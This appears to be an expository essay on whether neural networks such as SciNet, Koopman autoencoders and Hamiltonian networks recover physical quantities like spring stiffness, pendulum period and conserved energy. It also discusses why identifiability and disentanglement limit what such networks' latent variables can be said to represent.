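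None of this affects the forecasts, because the decoder can convert any of the three quantities into a position. SciNet has found the one number that governs the timing of these springs, but there is very little reason in the data to call it the spring constant rather than the period, or vice versa.

### What the experimenters supplied

Iten and colleagues write that SciNet found these parameters "without being given any physical concepts". That is true of the network's structure, but the way they chose the springs helped it find the parameters.

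In the paper's data, the spring's stiffness κ and friction b vary independently. If stiffer springs tended to have more friction, κ and b would carry information about each other, and the penalty would discourage the network from storing them in separate units. The network could reduce the penalty by storing κ in one unit and, in the other, how far the friction exceeds what is usual for that stiffness. Its forecasts would be just as good, but the second quantity has no standard textbook name. The paper acknowledges that finding the textbook variables depends on uncorrelated sampling, and leaves correlated data to future work.

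Fixing the amplitude and phase also kept the problem small. If both varied, there would be four degrees of freedom, too many for three latent units. Adding units would solve that for a spring, and one unit could still represent only the timing, because a spring's period does not depend on its amplitude.

The period would be harder to find with a true pendulum. Suppose the same experiment used frictionless pendulums whose lengths and amplitudes varied independently, with some wide swings. Two latent variables would be enough, and the obvious independent pair is length and amplitude. The period depends on both, so storing it alongside either one would violate the independence that the penalty rewards. If the network stored length and amplitude instead, the period would arise only inside the decoder, and examining the bottleneck wouldn't reveal it. A network like SciNet tends to recover the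 settings that the experimenter varied, and a pendulum's period is not one of them. SciNet could come so close to the period in the original experiment because one of the settings for a spring determines it.

### A collision and two planets

In two other experiments, the task itself narrowed down what the latent variables could be, and the identification is stronger.

In one of them, a particle circles on a rod 1 metre long until a second, free particle hits it. The encoder receives five timed positions of each particle before the collision, with a little random noise. The question contains five timed positions of the free particle after the collision, and a later time for which the network must predict where the particle on the rod will be. The bottleneck has a single unit.

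The total angular momentum J, which measures the rotation of the two particles about the centre, is the same before and after. With masses of 1 kg and a radius r, it is

$$J = r^2\omega - r\,v_x$$

where ω is now the rate at which the rod turns and v_x is the free particle's sideways velocity. The question reveals v_x after the collision. To get the new ω, all that is missing is J. The earlier velocities of the two particles matter only through this one combination, so a single unit that lets the decoder answer correctly must carry J or something equivalent to it. Iten and colleagues found that the unit did track J, and the error was below 4 per cent of the radius. A different question would have led to a different latent variable. If the network had to say how fast the free particle was moving before the collision, J would be useless by itself.

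The planetary experiment used another kind of constraint. The network received the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth in one week and had to predict them for the following weeks, up to 50 of them late in training. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from the lifetime of Copernicus, with circular orbits. Between one week and the next, the network could only add a constant to each of its two latent variables. It learned the constants during training.

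From Earth, Mars seems to slow down, reverse and move forward again, so no constant weekly step describes its direction. Seen from the Sun, the Earth advances by about 6.9° every week and Mars by about 3.7°. The network's latent variables were combinations of these two angles, and its predictions were accurate to within 0.4 per cent of a full circle. Krenn, in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, stresses that the network switched to a Sun-centred view "without explicitly being told to do so". Nobody supplied the angles, but the latent variables had to advance by a constant step, and very little else would have worked. Combinations of the angles met this requirement too, since their sum and their difference also advance by constant steps.

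This network also contains the orbital periods of the two planets, but they are in its weights, in the constants it adds every week, rather than in its activations. Every training example involved the same two planets, so the periods never changed and the encoder did not need to compute them. To find a period among the latent variables, one has to train the network on systems with different periods.

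### A length that seems to run backwards

*Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* (2021) presents a later network, ConSciNet, as a way to estimate physical parameters from observed motion without knowing the law of motion in advance. For the pendulum, the network produced a latent variable that the paper calls "length-like". The paper reports that the period falls as this variable rises, even though, by the paper's own formula, a pendulum's period grows with its length.

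The discrepancy may arise because the sign of a latent variable is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of a unit's activation and of the next layer's weights on it leaves the output unchanged. Training can therefore produce a unit whose activation rises or falls with the length, and *Joint Parameter Discovery and Generative Modeling of Dynamic Systems* notes that the sign carries no information. If the activation falls as the length grows, the period must fall as the activation rises. But the order of the values in one of the paper's tables suggests the opposite, so I consider this explanation likely at best.

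The label has the same weakness as SciNet's "frequency". A unit that stored the frequency, or the ratio g/L, would also rise as the period fell, and R² is the same whether a unit rises or falls with the quantity it is compared to. "Length-like" is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean that the unit stores the length itself.

### A network for the true pendulum

In *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2018) used the full pendulum equation, including the sine, so the period in their data does depend on the amplitude. They looked for coordinates in which a complicated motion becomes simple and linear, an idea that dates to the mathematician B. O. Koopman in 1931. For a pendulum, the simplest such motion is that of a point going round a circle at a constant rate.

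Their encoder receives the angle and the speed of the bob at a single instant and turns them into two latent variables, y₁ and y₂. An auxiliary network, with one hidden layer of 170 units, takes the squared radius y₁² + y₂² and outputs two numbers, a rate of rotation ω and a rate of growth μ. To move forward by a time step Δt, the computer calculates the angle φ = ωΔt and the factor s = exp(μΔt), and replaces the two latent variables with

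$$y_1' = s\,(y_1\cos\varphi - y_2\sin\varphi), \qquad y_2' = s\,(y_1\sin\varphi + y_2\cos\varphi)$$

This turns the point through the angle φ and multiplies its distance from the centre by s. A decoder converts the result back into an angle and a speed. Training mainly penalizes errors in reproducing the present state, errors in predicting future states, and differences between the rotated point and the point the encoder computes from the actual future state.

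In units of √(L/g), each recording lasts 1 unit of time, while even the smallest swings take 2π, or 6.28 units, so every recording covers less than a sixth of a cycle. The network can still learn the period because the 15,000 training recordings start all over the range of motion and a single encoder has to fit them all. Together, these fragments can trace one pendulum through a whole cycle. When the bob returns to its original angle and velocity, the encoder must output the original point. It must also give each state in between its own point, or the decoder could not tell them apart. The point therefore goes round the circle exactly once in one period T, so ωT = 2π. Any other value of the rate ω would cause errors somewhere.

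The widest swings in the data reach about 172°. Their period is 16.2 units, or 5.2 seconds for a one-metre pendulum, compared with 2.0 for tiny swings. The true ω falls from 1 for tiny swings to 0.39 for the widest. In the supplement to the preprint of the same title, Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017) give the learned values as about 0.95 and 0.4, with a minus sign that only indicates the direction of rotation. The error of about 5 per cent for tiny swings probably arises because they contribute little to a squared error. The learned μ stayed near zero, as it should for a pendulum without friction, although nothing forced it to.

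This is better evidence for a learned period than anything in the SciNet experiment. ω follows the period over a range in which the period more than doubles. Because ω is the angle through which the point turns per unit of time, it can't be replaced by its square or its logarithm, as a SciNet latent variable could. The network is also built to use ω in every forecast.

But Lusch and colleagues built that fixed job into the network. They specified that there should be one pair of coordinates, that the pair should rotate, and that the rate should depend only on its distance from the centre. They added the last requirement after a first version without it failed to settle on a unique, interpretable solution. So the network learned how a pendulum's frequency depends on the size of the swing, but it did not discover that a pendulum has a frequency or that the frequency depends on the swing's size.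 It learned this without the equation of motion or a formula for the energy.

The same design has passed two checks on systems whose frequency or growth rates do not vary. In one, a simple system with two constant rates of decay, −0.05 and −1, the learned rates stayed close to those values although they were free to change. In the other, a simplified model of the swirls that form in a fluid behind a cylinder, the network correctly learned that the frequency is constant and only the growth rate depends on the size of the oscillation. So the design does not seem to produce a varying frequency merely because its structure allows one.

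More recently, *Koopman-based linearization of preparatory EEG dynamics in Parkinson's disease* applied the design to electrical recordings of brain activity, with five input numbers and three latent variables. No formula gives the correct rates for a brain, so we can't make a comparison like the one between 0.95 and 1. This is one reason to study such networks on pendulums first.

In the pendulum network, the latent variables y₁ and y₂ rise and fall as the bob swings, and so does any weighted sum of them, but the radius √(y₁² + y₂²) stays constant. Lusch and colleagues found that this radius follows the pendulum's energy. A linear probe on y₁ and y₂ would miss both the energy and the period, though the auxiliary network can compute ω from y₁² + y₂² alone.

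All the pendulums in this experiment had the same length and none went over the top, so the radius and ω carry the same information. SciNet's springs varied in stiffness but not in amplitude, and these pendulums varied in amplitude but not in length. Neither dataset could therefore contain two pendulums that differ in both length and amplitude but have the same period. An experiment that included such pairs would also need a different input from the one Lusch and colleagues used, because the angle and speed at a single instant are not enough to determine a pendulum's length.

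## Can a network discover a conserved quantity such as energy?

In the pendulum network of Lusch and colleagues, a radius came to vary with the energy because that helped the network forecast the motion. Other researchers train networks solely to find a conserved quantity. They assume that some quantity stays constant during each motion and use training to identify it.

Each trajectory in the data is a series of states. For a pendulum of fixed length, a state consists of the angle θ and the rate v at which the angle changes. The network computes one number f(θ, v) from each state. This number should stay the same along each trajectory but differ between trajectories.

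Without the second requirement, the problem has a useless solution. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every state, so its output is constant along every trajectory. In *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, Ha and Jeong (2021) trained a network only to keep its output constant within each of 20 groups of artificial data. The loss soon fell almost to zero, and the network's output was nearly the same for all 20 groups.

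### Four ways to look for something constant

Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, turned the two requirements into a yes-or-no question: do two states belong to the same trajectory? A Siamese network consists of two copies of one network with shared weights. Each copy receives one state and ends in a single unit, a bottleneck. The computer then calculates

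$$P(\text{different}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(w\,(f(x)-f(x'))^2+b\right)$$

where the sigmoid is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Half of the training pairs come from the same trajectory and half do not. A constant f gives the same answer for every pair, so it is right only half the time.

Wetzel and colleagues tested this on a planet orbiting a star rather than on a pendulum. The network classified about 97 per cent of new pairs correctly. To find out what the bottleneck unit computed, they fitted polynomials in the planet's position and velocity to its activation. A degree-two polynomial fitted with an R² of 0.994 and was almost exactly −403 times the angular momentum. The unit tracked the planet's energy, which is also conserved, only when every orbit had the same angular momentum.

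One quantity that tells most trajectories apart is enough for this task, so training does little to make the network learn a second. Later methods search for several quantities, one at a time. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) reviews one such method, neural deflation, which changes the loss after each discovery so that the next quantity can't be a function of those already found.

Ha and Jeong's own network, ConservNet, needs no pairs. They add random noise ε to the states, which pushes them off their trajectories, and require the output to vary there:

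$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big(\text{Var}[f(x_i)] + \big|\,Q-\text{Var}[f(x_i+\varepsilon)]\,\big|\Big)$$

Here i indexes the trajectories and Q is a constant set to 1. A constant function makes the first term zero but the second equal to Q, so training has to produce a function that isn't constant.

Ha and Jeong tried ConservNet on a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The network trained on the first 654 of 818 states in an 8.18-second recording, and its output stayed steady for the remaining 1.6 seconds too. That alone is weak evidence of a conserved quantity, because the recording covers only one trajectory and a function can be constant along one trajectory but vary along others. For example, when a simple pendulum has energy Ē = 0.5, in the units of the first section, the function (Ē − 0.5)θ is zero throughout the swing and changes when noise pushes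 the state off the trajectory. But when Ē = 1, the same function equals 0.5θ, which varies as the bob moves. Better evidence is that two-dimensional slices of the learned function look similar to slices of the energy formula, though Ha and Jeong give no R² for this comparison.

They also found the Siamese network unreliable. With the same settings, it classified 99.75 per cent of the test pairs correctly in one run and 50.03 per cent in the next.

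*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) introduced a method that counts conserved quantities without computing them. A pendulum's state is a point in a plane, with θ on one axis and v on the other. Because energy is conserved, the point stays on a curve. In general, a system with N state variables and n independent conserved quantities is confined to a set of N − n dimensions, so subtracting the measured dimension of a long trajectory from N gives n.

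To measure it, the computer takes a point on the trajectory, moves it a short way in a random direction, and uses a network to pull it back. The network has learned to do this by removing noise from recorded states. After 10,000 repetitions, the points are spread along the trajectory but hardly at all at right angles to it. With two state variables, each direction would account for half of the spread if nothing were conserved. Liu and Tegmark count one conserved quantity for each direction that accounts for less than 5 per cent of the spread, a tenth of that share.

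The method correctly found one conserved quantity for a spring oscillator and one for a double pendulum. It found two when the double pendulum made small swings, because the motion then splits into two independent oscillations, each with its own energy. It found three at a release angle of about 65°, because there the double pendulum repeats its motion exactly and traces a closed curve in its four-dimensional space of states. The count of three applies only to that trajectory, not to double pendulums in general. A pendulum clock would cause a similar problem. Its mechanism brings every swing to the same amplitude, so the bob's state ends up on a closed curve, and the method would count a conserved quantity even though the bob doesn't keep the energy it started with.

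*Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić, 2022) looks for conserved quantities without a neural network. It treats each trajectory as a cloud of 200 points in the plane of θ and v. For each pair of clouds, it finds the way to move the points of one onto the points of the other that minimizes the average squared distance moved. The square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the clouds. Diffusion maps then use these distances to place every trajectory on a map, with similar clouds close together. Because each trajectory becomes a single point, any quantity read from the map is automatically constant along that trajectory.

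For 200 pendulums with energies from 0 to 2, the map needed only one coordinate. That coordinate had a rank correlation of 0.9997 with the energy, where 1 means an identical ordering of the pendulums. With heavy noise, the correlation was still 0.9978. For planetary orbits, the size and direction of the ellipse came before the angular momentum, the reverse of the Siamese network's order.

The map ignores the order of the states in time. For a spring oscillator, it works nearly as well from positions alone. But if only angles were recorded, the map would place a long and a short pendulum with the same amplitude at the same point, although their periods differ, because both spend the same share of their time at every angle.

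### Energy, its square, the turning angle or the period?

Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. As a frictionless pendulum swings back and forth, its energy stays constant, and so do the square of the energy, the turning angle (the amplitude) and the period. The table gives all four quantities for a one-metre pendulum. The last column is the R² of the best straight-line fit between each quantity and the energy, for energies spread evenly from 0 to 2.

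| Quantity | Swing to 60° | Swing to 90° | Swing to 170° | R² with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Ē | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.985 | 1 |
| Energy squared | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.94 | 0.94 |
| Turning angle | 60° | 90° | 170° | 0.99 |
| Period | 2.15 s | 2.37 s | 4.89 s | 0.72 |

All four quantities rise together, so each is constant during a swing and differs between different swings. In the pendulum data of Lu and colleagues, the map's coordinate has the same rank correlation with the period as with the energy, so reporting that the method had found the period would be just as accurate.

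For the spring oscillator, Lu and colleagues derived that the coordinate should be cos(π√(E/E₀)), where E₀ is the highest energy in the data. The computed coordinate matched this formula with an R² of 0.9995. If the energies are evenly spread, a linear fit of energy to this coordinate has an R² of only about 0.90. Wetzel and colleagues likewise point out that a bottleneck unit generally stores a deformed version of an observable.

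To test whether two functions differ only by such a deformation, *AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) plots the learned function against a known one for many states. If the points fall on a curve rather than filling an area, the two functions are versions of the same quantity. For a single pendulum, this plot would give a curve for every quantity in the table, so it can't show which name is right.

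### From a function to a formula

A trained network gives the value of f for any state but does not give a formula for f. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of values. It combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and cosine, and keeps the combinations that fit well without being too long.

Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so the search needs a further condition to have a definite answer. Liu and Tegmark chose two trajectories and required the formula to equal 1 on the first and 2 on the second. They recovered 10 of 13 formulas, including the energy of the spring oscillator and of a double pendulum making small swings. The search failed for the double pendulum making wide swings, where the energy formula contains three cosines.

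AI Poincaré 2.0 starts from the equations of motion, so it can test a formula directly. In units of √(L/g), f is conserved for a simple pendulum if

$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} - \sin\theta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = 0$$

For the energy, ½v² + 1 − cos θ, the two terms in the rate of change are −v sin θ and v sin θ, which cancel. The computer tries formulas in order of length and rejects any that fails at even one of ten test states. This search found 16 of 20 conservation laws.

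The order of the search also determines whether the conserved quantity we get is the energy, the turning angle or the period. The turning angle is arccos(cos θ − ½v²), which is longer than a formula for the energy, and the period requires an elliptic integral. A search that tries short formulas first would therefore reach the energy before either of them, or v² − 2 cos θ, which is twice the energy minus 2. The network supplies a function that is constant along trajectories, and the search expresses it in the form physicists use because they also prefer short formulas.

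The result also depends on which terms are permitted in the formula. Wetzel and colleagues couldn't find a formula for the planet's energy with polynomials alone, but succeeded once they added 1/r, where r is the distance from the star. For a pendulum in wide swings, someone has to include the cosine among the permitted terms.

A function can also be constant along every recorded trajectory without being a law like the conservation of energy. A damped oscillator spirals towards rest, but a function that gives each spiral its own number is constant along it. Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, explain that any system with d state variables has d − 1 independent conserved quantities near any state that is not at rest. They therefore enlarge the region of states step by step and check how many of these quantities remain. For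 the damped oscillator, the spirals crowd together around the point of rest, so a smooth function can't give them different numbers there. Liu and colleagues found that their network did worst at moderate friction. With very weak friction, it learned a function of the distance from rest, which is the energy in another form, although the energy was slowly decreasing.

Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, tries to exclude false discoveries by rejecting formulas that vary too much along a trajectory or too little between trajectories. On nine simulated systems, the method found a law in all four that Ray lists as having one, and in none of the other five. But one of those five is a double pendulum, which conserves energy if it has no friction, so the method may have missed a law there.

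### Networks with conservation built in

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had a different aim. They wanted forecasts that don't gain or lose energy, so they built conservation into the calculation. Their network receives a position q and a momentum p and outputs one number, H. The computer then derives the motion from the slopes of H:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

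These are Hamilton's equations, and in real mechanics H is usually the total energy. Training adjusts the network until the derived motion matches the data. The rate at which H changes along the motion is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

This holds for any H, including the output of a network with random weights. Conservation is therefore built into a Hamiltonian network, and training only determines which function is conserved. If the network forecasts the motion well, that function has to resemble the energy.

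In their most ambitious test, Greydanus and colleagues used pictures of a pendulum that swung at most 30° to either side. The input was two successive frames of 28 by 28 pixels, since a single frame doesn't show the speed. An autoencoder compressed them to two latent variables, which the Hamiltonian network used as its q and p. An extra term in the loss made the second latent variable resemble the rate of change of the first. *Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (2019) notes that this assumption suits the simple pendulum but not systems in general.

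Greydanus and colleagues compared the Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one that predicted changes in the latent variables directly. Their losses on test data were almost the same, 0.018 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.017 for the ordinary one. But when both ran for hundreds of frames, the ordinary network's pendulum soon lost energy. Its mean squared energy error was 0.0093, about 60 times the Hamiltonian network's 0.00015.

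In the same experiments, with readings from a real pendulum, the Hamiltonian network had a smaller energy error than the ordinary network but nearly three times its test loss. Conserving energy was a handicap here because the pendulum had a little friction, which a Hamiltonian network of this kind cannot represent.

### Accurate forecasts that don't conserve energy

*Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether networks can find the energy and whether accurate forecasts conserve it. The study was a course project at Yale with a single training run per condition, so small differences in its results mean little.

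The simulations covered a thrown ball, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, all without friction. Each trajectory had 200 states, 0.005 seconds apart. The pendulum was one metre long and swung up to about 117°, far enough for its period to vary noticeably.

They trained three kinds of network to find the energy. The first, a "black box", had four hidden layers of 256 units and no built-in physics. The second could only form weighted sums of listed terms, such as v² and cos θ. The third, a structured network, added a function of the speed to a function of the position, as the true energy does. The basic loss penalized outputs that changed along a trajectory or varied too little between trajectories. Most versions added a term that pulled the output at the start of each trajectory towards the true energy, up to scale and offset. The table gives the R² between the output and the true energy.

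| Network | Thrown ball | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, basic loss only | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Black box, with true energies | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Listed terms, with true energies, short training | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.956 |
| Structured, with true energies | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Only the first row is a test of discovery, and there the network failed on both oscillating systems. Bukowski and colleagues suggest that many conserved quantities satisfy the basic loss and that the network needs help to select the energy. That can't be the whole explanation for the pendulum, because any smooth function that is constant along all its swings is a function of the energy, so there is no independent conserved quantity to find. Either the network's output rose and fell again as the energy increased, which could bring R² close to zero, or it was not constant along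 each swing.

The second possibility is quite plausible because the loss compares only neighbouring states, which are 0.005 seconds apart and hardly differ. A network that output the bob's angle in radians would receive a penalty of only about 0.0001 for changing within a trajectory, and its output would vary a great deal between trajectories. Each recording also lasts just one second, about half of a full swing there and back. ConservNet's loss compares all the states of a trajectory, so it would penalize the angle much more heavily.

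A network can score fairly well after finding only part of the energy. After short training on the pendulum, the network with listed terms relied mainly on v² and missed the cosine, so it had found the kinetic energy but not the potential energy, yet it reached an R² of 0.781. With more data and longer training, it reached 0.9998. Bukowski and colleagues also recovered the exact formula, 0.50v² − 9.81 cos θ, by symbolic regression, but they fitted it to the true energies rather than to a network's output, and they say that this is not a discovery.

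The forecasts came from a diffusion model, a network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Given the present state, the model generated the change to the next state, and repeating this step produced a trajectory. For the pendulum, the mean squared error was 0.00034. Yet the energy, which should have stayed constant, had a standard deviation of 0.023 within a trajectory, 36,000 times that of the simulated pendulums used for training. The ratio was 7,500 for the thrown ball and 23,000 for the spring.

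These ratios make the forecasts sound worse than they were. In the training data the energy varied only through rounding and similar numerical errors, with a standard deviation of less than a millionth for the pendulum and about 15 millionths for the thrown ball, so even a small error in a forecast gives a large ratio. If the starting angles and speeds were evenly spread, the energies of different pendulums had a standard deviation of about 3.3, and the wobble of 0.023 is less than 1 per cent of this. Small errors in the state would also produce a wobble of about this size. For example, if a bob moves at 1 radian per second and the forecast of its speed is off by 0.02, the energy is off by about 0.02.

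An accurate short forecast implies that energy is roughly conserved for as long as the forecast stays accurate, but not that the network has learned a conservation law. A network that had learned one could get the timing of a swing wrong and still get the energy right, whereas this model's errors changed the energy too. Moreover, a perfect forecast would conserve energy even if no unit in the network computed it.

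The diffusion model had information about energy at every step, because it received the output of one of the invariant-finding networks. After each step, the computer also moved the new state back towards the starting energy, using the structured network's estimates. But even with an R² of 0.9999, that network's estimates can typically be off by about 0.03, so the correction could leave a wobble as large as the one observed.

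## Does the data determine which variable a network learns?

A pendulum's energy, the square of that energy and the turning angle all work equally well as conserved quantities, because each is a function of the others. If the bottleneck has two units, the network can also mix two quantities so thoroughly that neither unit stores anything a physicist would recognize. Whether the data rule out such mixtures depends heavily on what else the experimenter assumes.

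### Three networks with the same forecasts

Take the damped springs of the SciNet experiment again, with a mass of 1 kg, a stiffness κ between 5 and 10 kg/s² and a friction b between 0.5 and 1 kg/s. If the amplitude starts at 1 metre, the position after t seconds is

$$x(t) = e^{-bt/2}\cos\!\left(t\sqrt{\kappa - b^2/4}\right)$$

Suppose one network stores κ and b in its two latent units. Another stores the period T and the decay time τ, in which the amplitude falls to 37 per cent of its starting value:

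$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{\kappa-b^2/4}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{b}$$

Yet another stores two mixtures of the numerical values of κ and b:

$$u = \kappa/5 + 2b, \qquad v = \kappa/5 - 2b$$

A decoder that receives T and τ has to compute e^(−t/τ) cos(2πt/T), which is if anything easier than the original formula. A decoder that receives u and v can recover κ = 5(u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/4 and go on from there. For three springs, the stored values and the forecasts are:

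| Spring | κ, b | T, τ | u, v | Position after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5, 0.75 | 2.32 s, 2.67 s | 3.0, 0 | −0.625 m |
| B (more friction than A) | 7.5, 1.00 | 2.33 s, 2.00 s | 3.5, −0.5 | −0.546 m |
| C (stiffer than A) | 10, 0.75 | 2.00 s, 2.67 s | 3.5, 0.5 | −0.687 m |

Spring B differs from A only in its friction, but both u and v change. The network makes the same forecasts whichever pair it stores.

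The same trick works for any network. Let g be the encoder, f the decoder and h any invertible change of variables. Add h to the end of the encoder and its inverse to the start of the decoder, and the output is

$$f\big(h^{-1}(h(g(x)))\big) = f(g(x))$$

The two networks agree on every recording, so collecting more recordings of the same kind can't help to choose between them. (A small decoder might find some variables easier to work with than others, but that is a fact about the decoder and not about springs.)

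A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix it, up to stated changes such as rescaling or reordering. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) gives a simple example of quantities that are not identifiable. In the equation dx/dt = abx, only the product ab affects the motion, so a = 2 and b = 3 produce the same data as a = 1 and b = 6, and no method can recover a alone. For the springs, different values of κ and b produce different recordings, so anyone who looks for κ and b can find them. But the recordings give no reason to look for κ and b rather than T and τ.

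### Does it help to require independence?

SciNet's cost function favours latent variables that vary independently of one another. Iten and colleagues describe this requirement as "a choice we have to make" rather than a property of the physical system.

In their data, it does rule out u and v, which are uncorrelated but not independent. When u is 3, v can be anything from −1 to 1, but when u is at its maximum of 4, which takes the stiffest spring and the most friction, v has to be 0. Plotting u against v for many springs gives a square standing on one corner. Independent component analysis, a method that can separate two voices recorded by two microphones, would turn the square upright and recover κ and b, apart from their order and scale.

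The method depends on the square's corners. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that if the factors follow bell curves, no one can tell how they have been rotated, because the cloud of points is then round (after rescaling) and looks the same from every angle.

The method also needs the mixing to be linear. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if any mixing function is allowed. For the springs, one solution has the position after 1 second as its first variable. Its second variable is the spring's rank, by position after 1.5 seconds, among all springs with the same position after 1 second. This rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the first variable is, so the two are independent.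 Together they give both positions, which determine κ and b. Independence alone therefore can't show that a spring's stiffness is a more fundamental property than its position after 1 second.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one latent variable. The theorem assumes at least two factors z₁, z₂ and so on, which are independent, so that their joint probability density is the product of the separate ones. It follows that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although

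$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Each new variable thus depends on every old one. The recordings have the same distribution whether we take z or f(z) as their source, so a method that receives only recordings can't tell which is right, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other.

We can build such a function for the springs. We rank them from 0 to 1 by stiffness, and separately by friction. We then convert each rank to the corresponding place on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. Plotted on these values, the springs form a round cloud. We rotate the cloud by 45° and convert the new coordinates back to ranks. A spring in the middle of both rankings stays at (0.5, 0.5). If we raise its stiffness rank to 0.8, the new ranks are 0.72 and 0.72. If we raise its friction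 rank to 0.8 instead, they are 0.72 and 0.28. Both new variables mix stiffness with friction, yet they are independent and evenly spread, just as the original rankings are.

### Why SciNet could still succeed

Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem still allows disentanglement in practice. To succeed, a method needs a built-in preference that suits the data. In SciNet, one such preference comes from the noise.

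SciNet adds noise to each latent unit separately and penalizes precision. In the spring data, a typical difference in stiffness changes the positions almost four times as much as a typical difference in friction. A network that keeps the two apart can store stiffness precisely and friction roughly. If each unit holds an equal mixture of the two, both units need to be fairly precise, because an error in either is partly an error in stiffness. A rough calculation, which treats the effects of noise as linear, suggests that the 45° rotation would raise SciNet's loss by about 0.0005. That is a little more than the square of its 2 per cent forecast error, so training should tend to avoid the mixture.

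But this reason depends on the springs the experimenters chose. If friction had varied nearly four times as widely, it would have mattered about as much as stiffness, and most of the preference would have disappeared.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether preferences of this kind are enough in practice. They trained 12,600 networks, using six methods, six strengths of the penalty and 50 random seeds on each of seven sets of images with known factors. The methods were all variational autoencoders like SciNet, but without a question input. The random seed and the settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the method did. They did not find a way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without using the true factors.

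They also found that a stronger penalty, which acts on the noisy values z, generally made those values less correlated. But researchers usually interpret the means μ, and for four of the five methods that they plotted, these generally became more correlated. The scoring is also uncertain. *Challenging Common Assumptions* compared six measures of disentanglement, and the longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that these measures do not always give the same answer about which representations are disentangled.

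Two spring parameters are much easier to separate than the factors behind a picture, so these results don't cast doubt on the plots Iten and colleagues published. They also state that they didn't choose their examples by whether SciNet worked. But they could tell that it had worked because they plotted the latent variables against the stiffness κ and the friction b, which someone who had never heard of stiffness or friction could not have done.

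### Assumptions that make a variable identifiable

The most powerful assumption is that we know the form of the equation of motion. Yao and colleagues prove that if we do, and different parameters always produce different motions, then fitting the equation's solution to the data recovers the parameters without rescaling or mixing them. They tested this on 63 known systems and on a pole balanced on a cart, with 100 sets of parameters for each, and the estimates were highly accurate.

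For the springs, this means that somebody who writes the equation as ẍ = −κx − bẋ gets κ and b. But the same equation can also be written as

$$\ddot{x} = -\left(\frac{4\pi^2}{T^2}+\frac{1}{\tau^2}\right)x - \frac{2}{\tau}\,\dot{x}$$

and somebody who starts from this version gets T and τ. The data supply the values, and the person who writes the equation decides which quantities they are values of.

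Without a known equation, the parameters are in general not identifiable, as Yao and colleagues conclude from the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. What can help is to know that two recordings have something in common. Suppose that x and x̃ are recordings of the same type of system and share some of their parameters, a block S. An encoder g and a decoder F̂ then train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|g(x)_S - g(\tilde{x})_S\|^2 + \|\hat F(g(x)) - x\|^2 + \|\hat F(g(\tilde{x})) - \tilde{x}\|^2$$

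The first term forces the latent units assigned to the block to have the same values for both recordings. The other two force the latent variables to contain enough information to reconstruct each recording, so the network can't satisfy the first term by storing a constant. Under the same conditions as before, and with smooth functions and unlimited data, the block's units are an invertible function of the shared parameters. If the block contains one parameter, the network recovers it, though its scale may be stretched. If it contains several, the units may mix them.

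This would work for pendulums whose length and amplitude vary. If we pair recordings of one pendulum released at two different angles, the shared unit has to store the length or an invertible function of it, such as its square root. Similarly, we could make the unit store the period by pairing pendulums that have different lengths and amplitudes but keep time with each other, like A and B in the table of equal periods above. An experimenter can find such pairs without a formula by swinging pendulums side by side and watching which ones stay in step. But the experimenter has then supplied the idea that timing is what matters, and the network only learns to extract the period from a single recording.

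Yao and colleagues tried pairing on simulated winds around the globe. The simulations differed in a parameter called layer thickness, and the network had 12 latent units in three blocks of four. Recordings from different places in the same simulation shared the first block. A classifier could predict the layer thickness almost perfectly from that block but poorly from the other two. For two comparison networks, one trained without the pairs and one with an ordinary decoder, the classifier scored about 60 per cent on every block. The layer thickness was therefore encoded in the block the theorem predicts, though the theorem doesn't determine how it is distributed across that block's four units.

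Labels can also help. Suppose each spring is labeled with the workshop that made it, and the spread of stiffness and friction differs between workshops. Mixtures of the two that happen to be independent for one workshop's springs will usually not be independent for another's.

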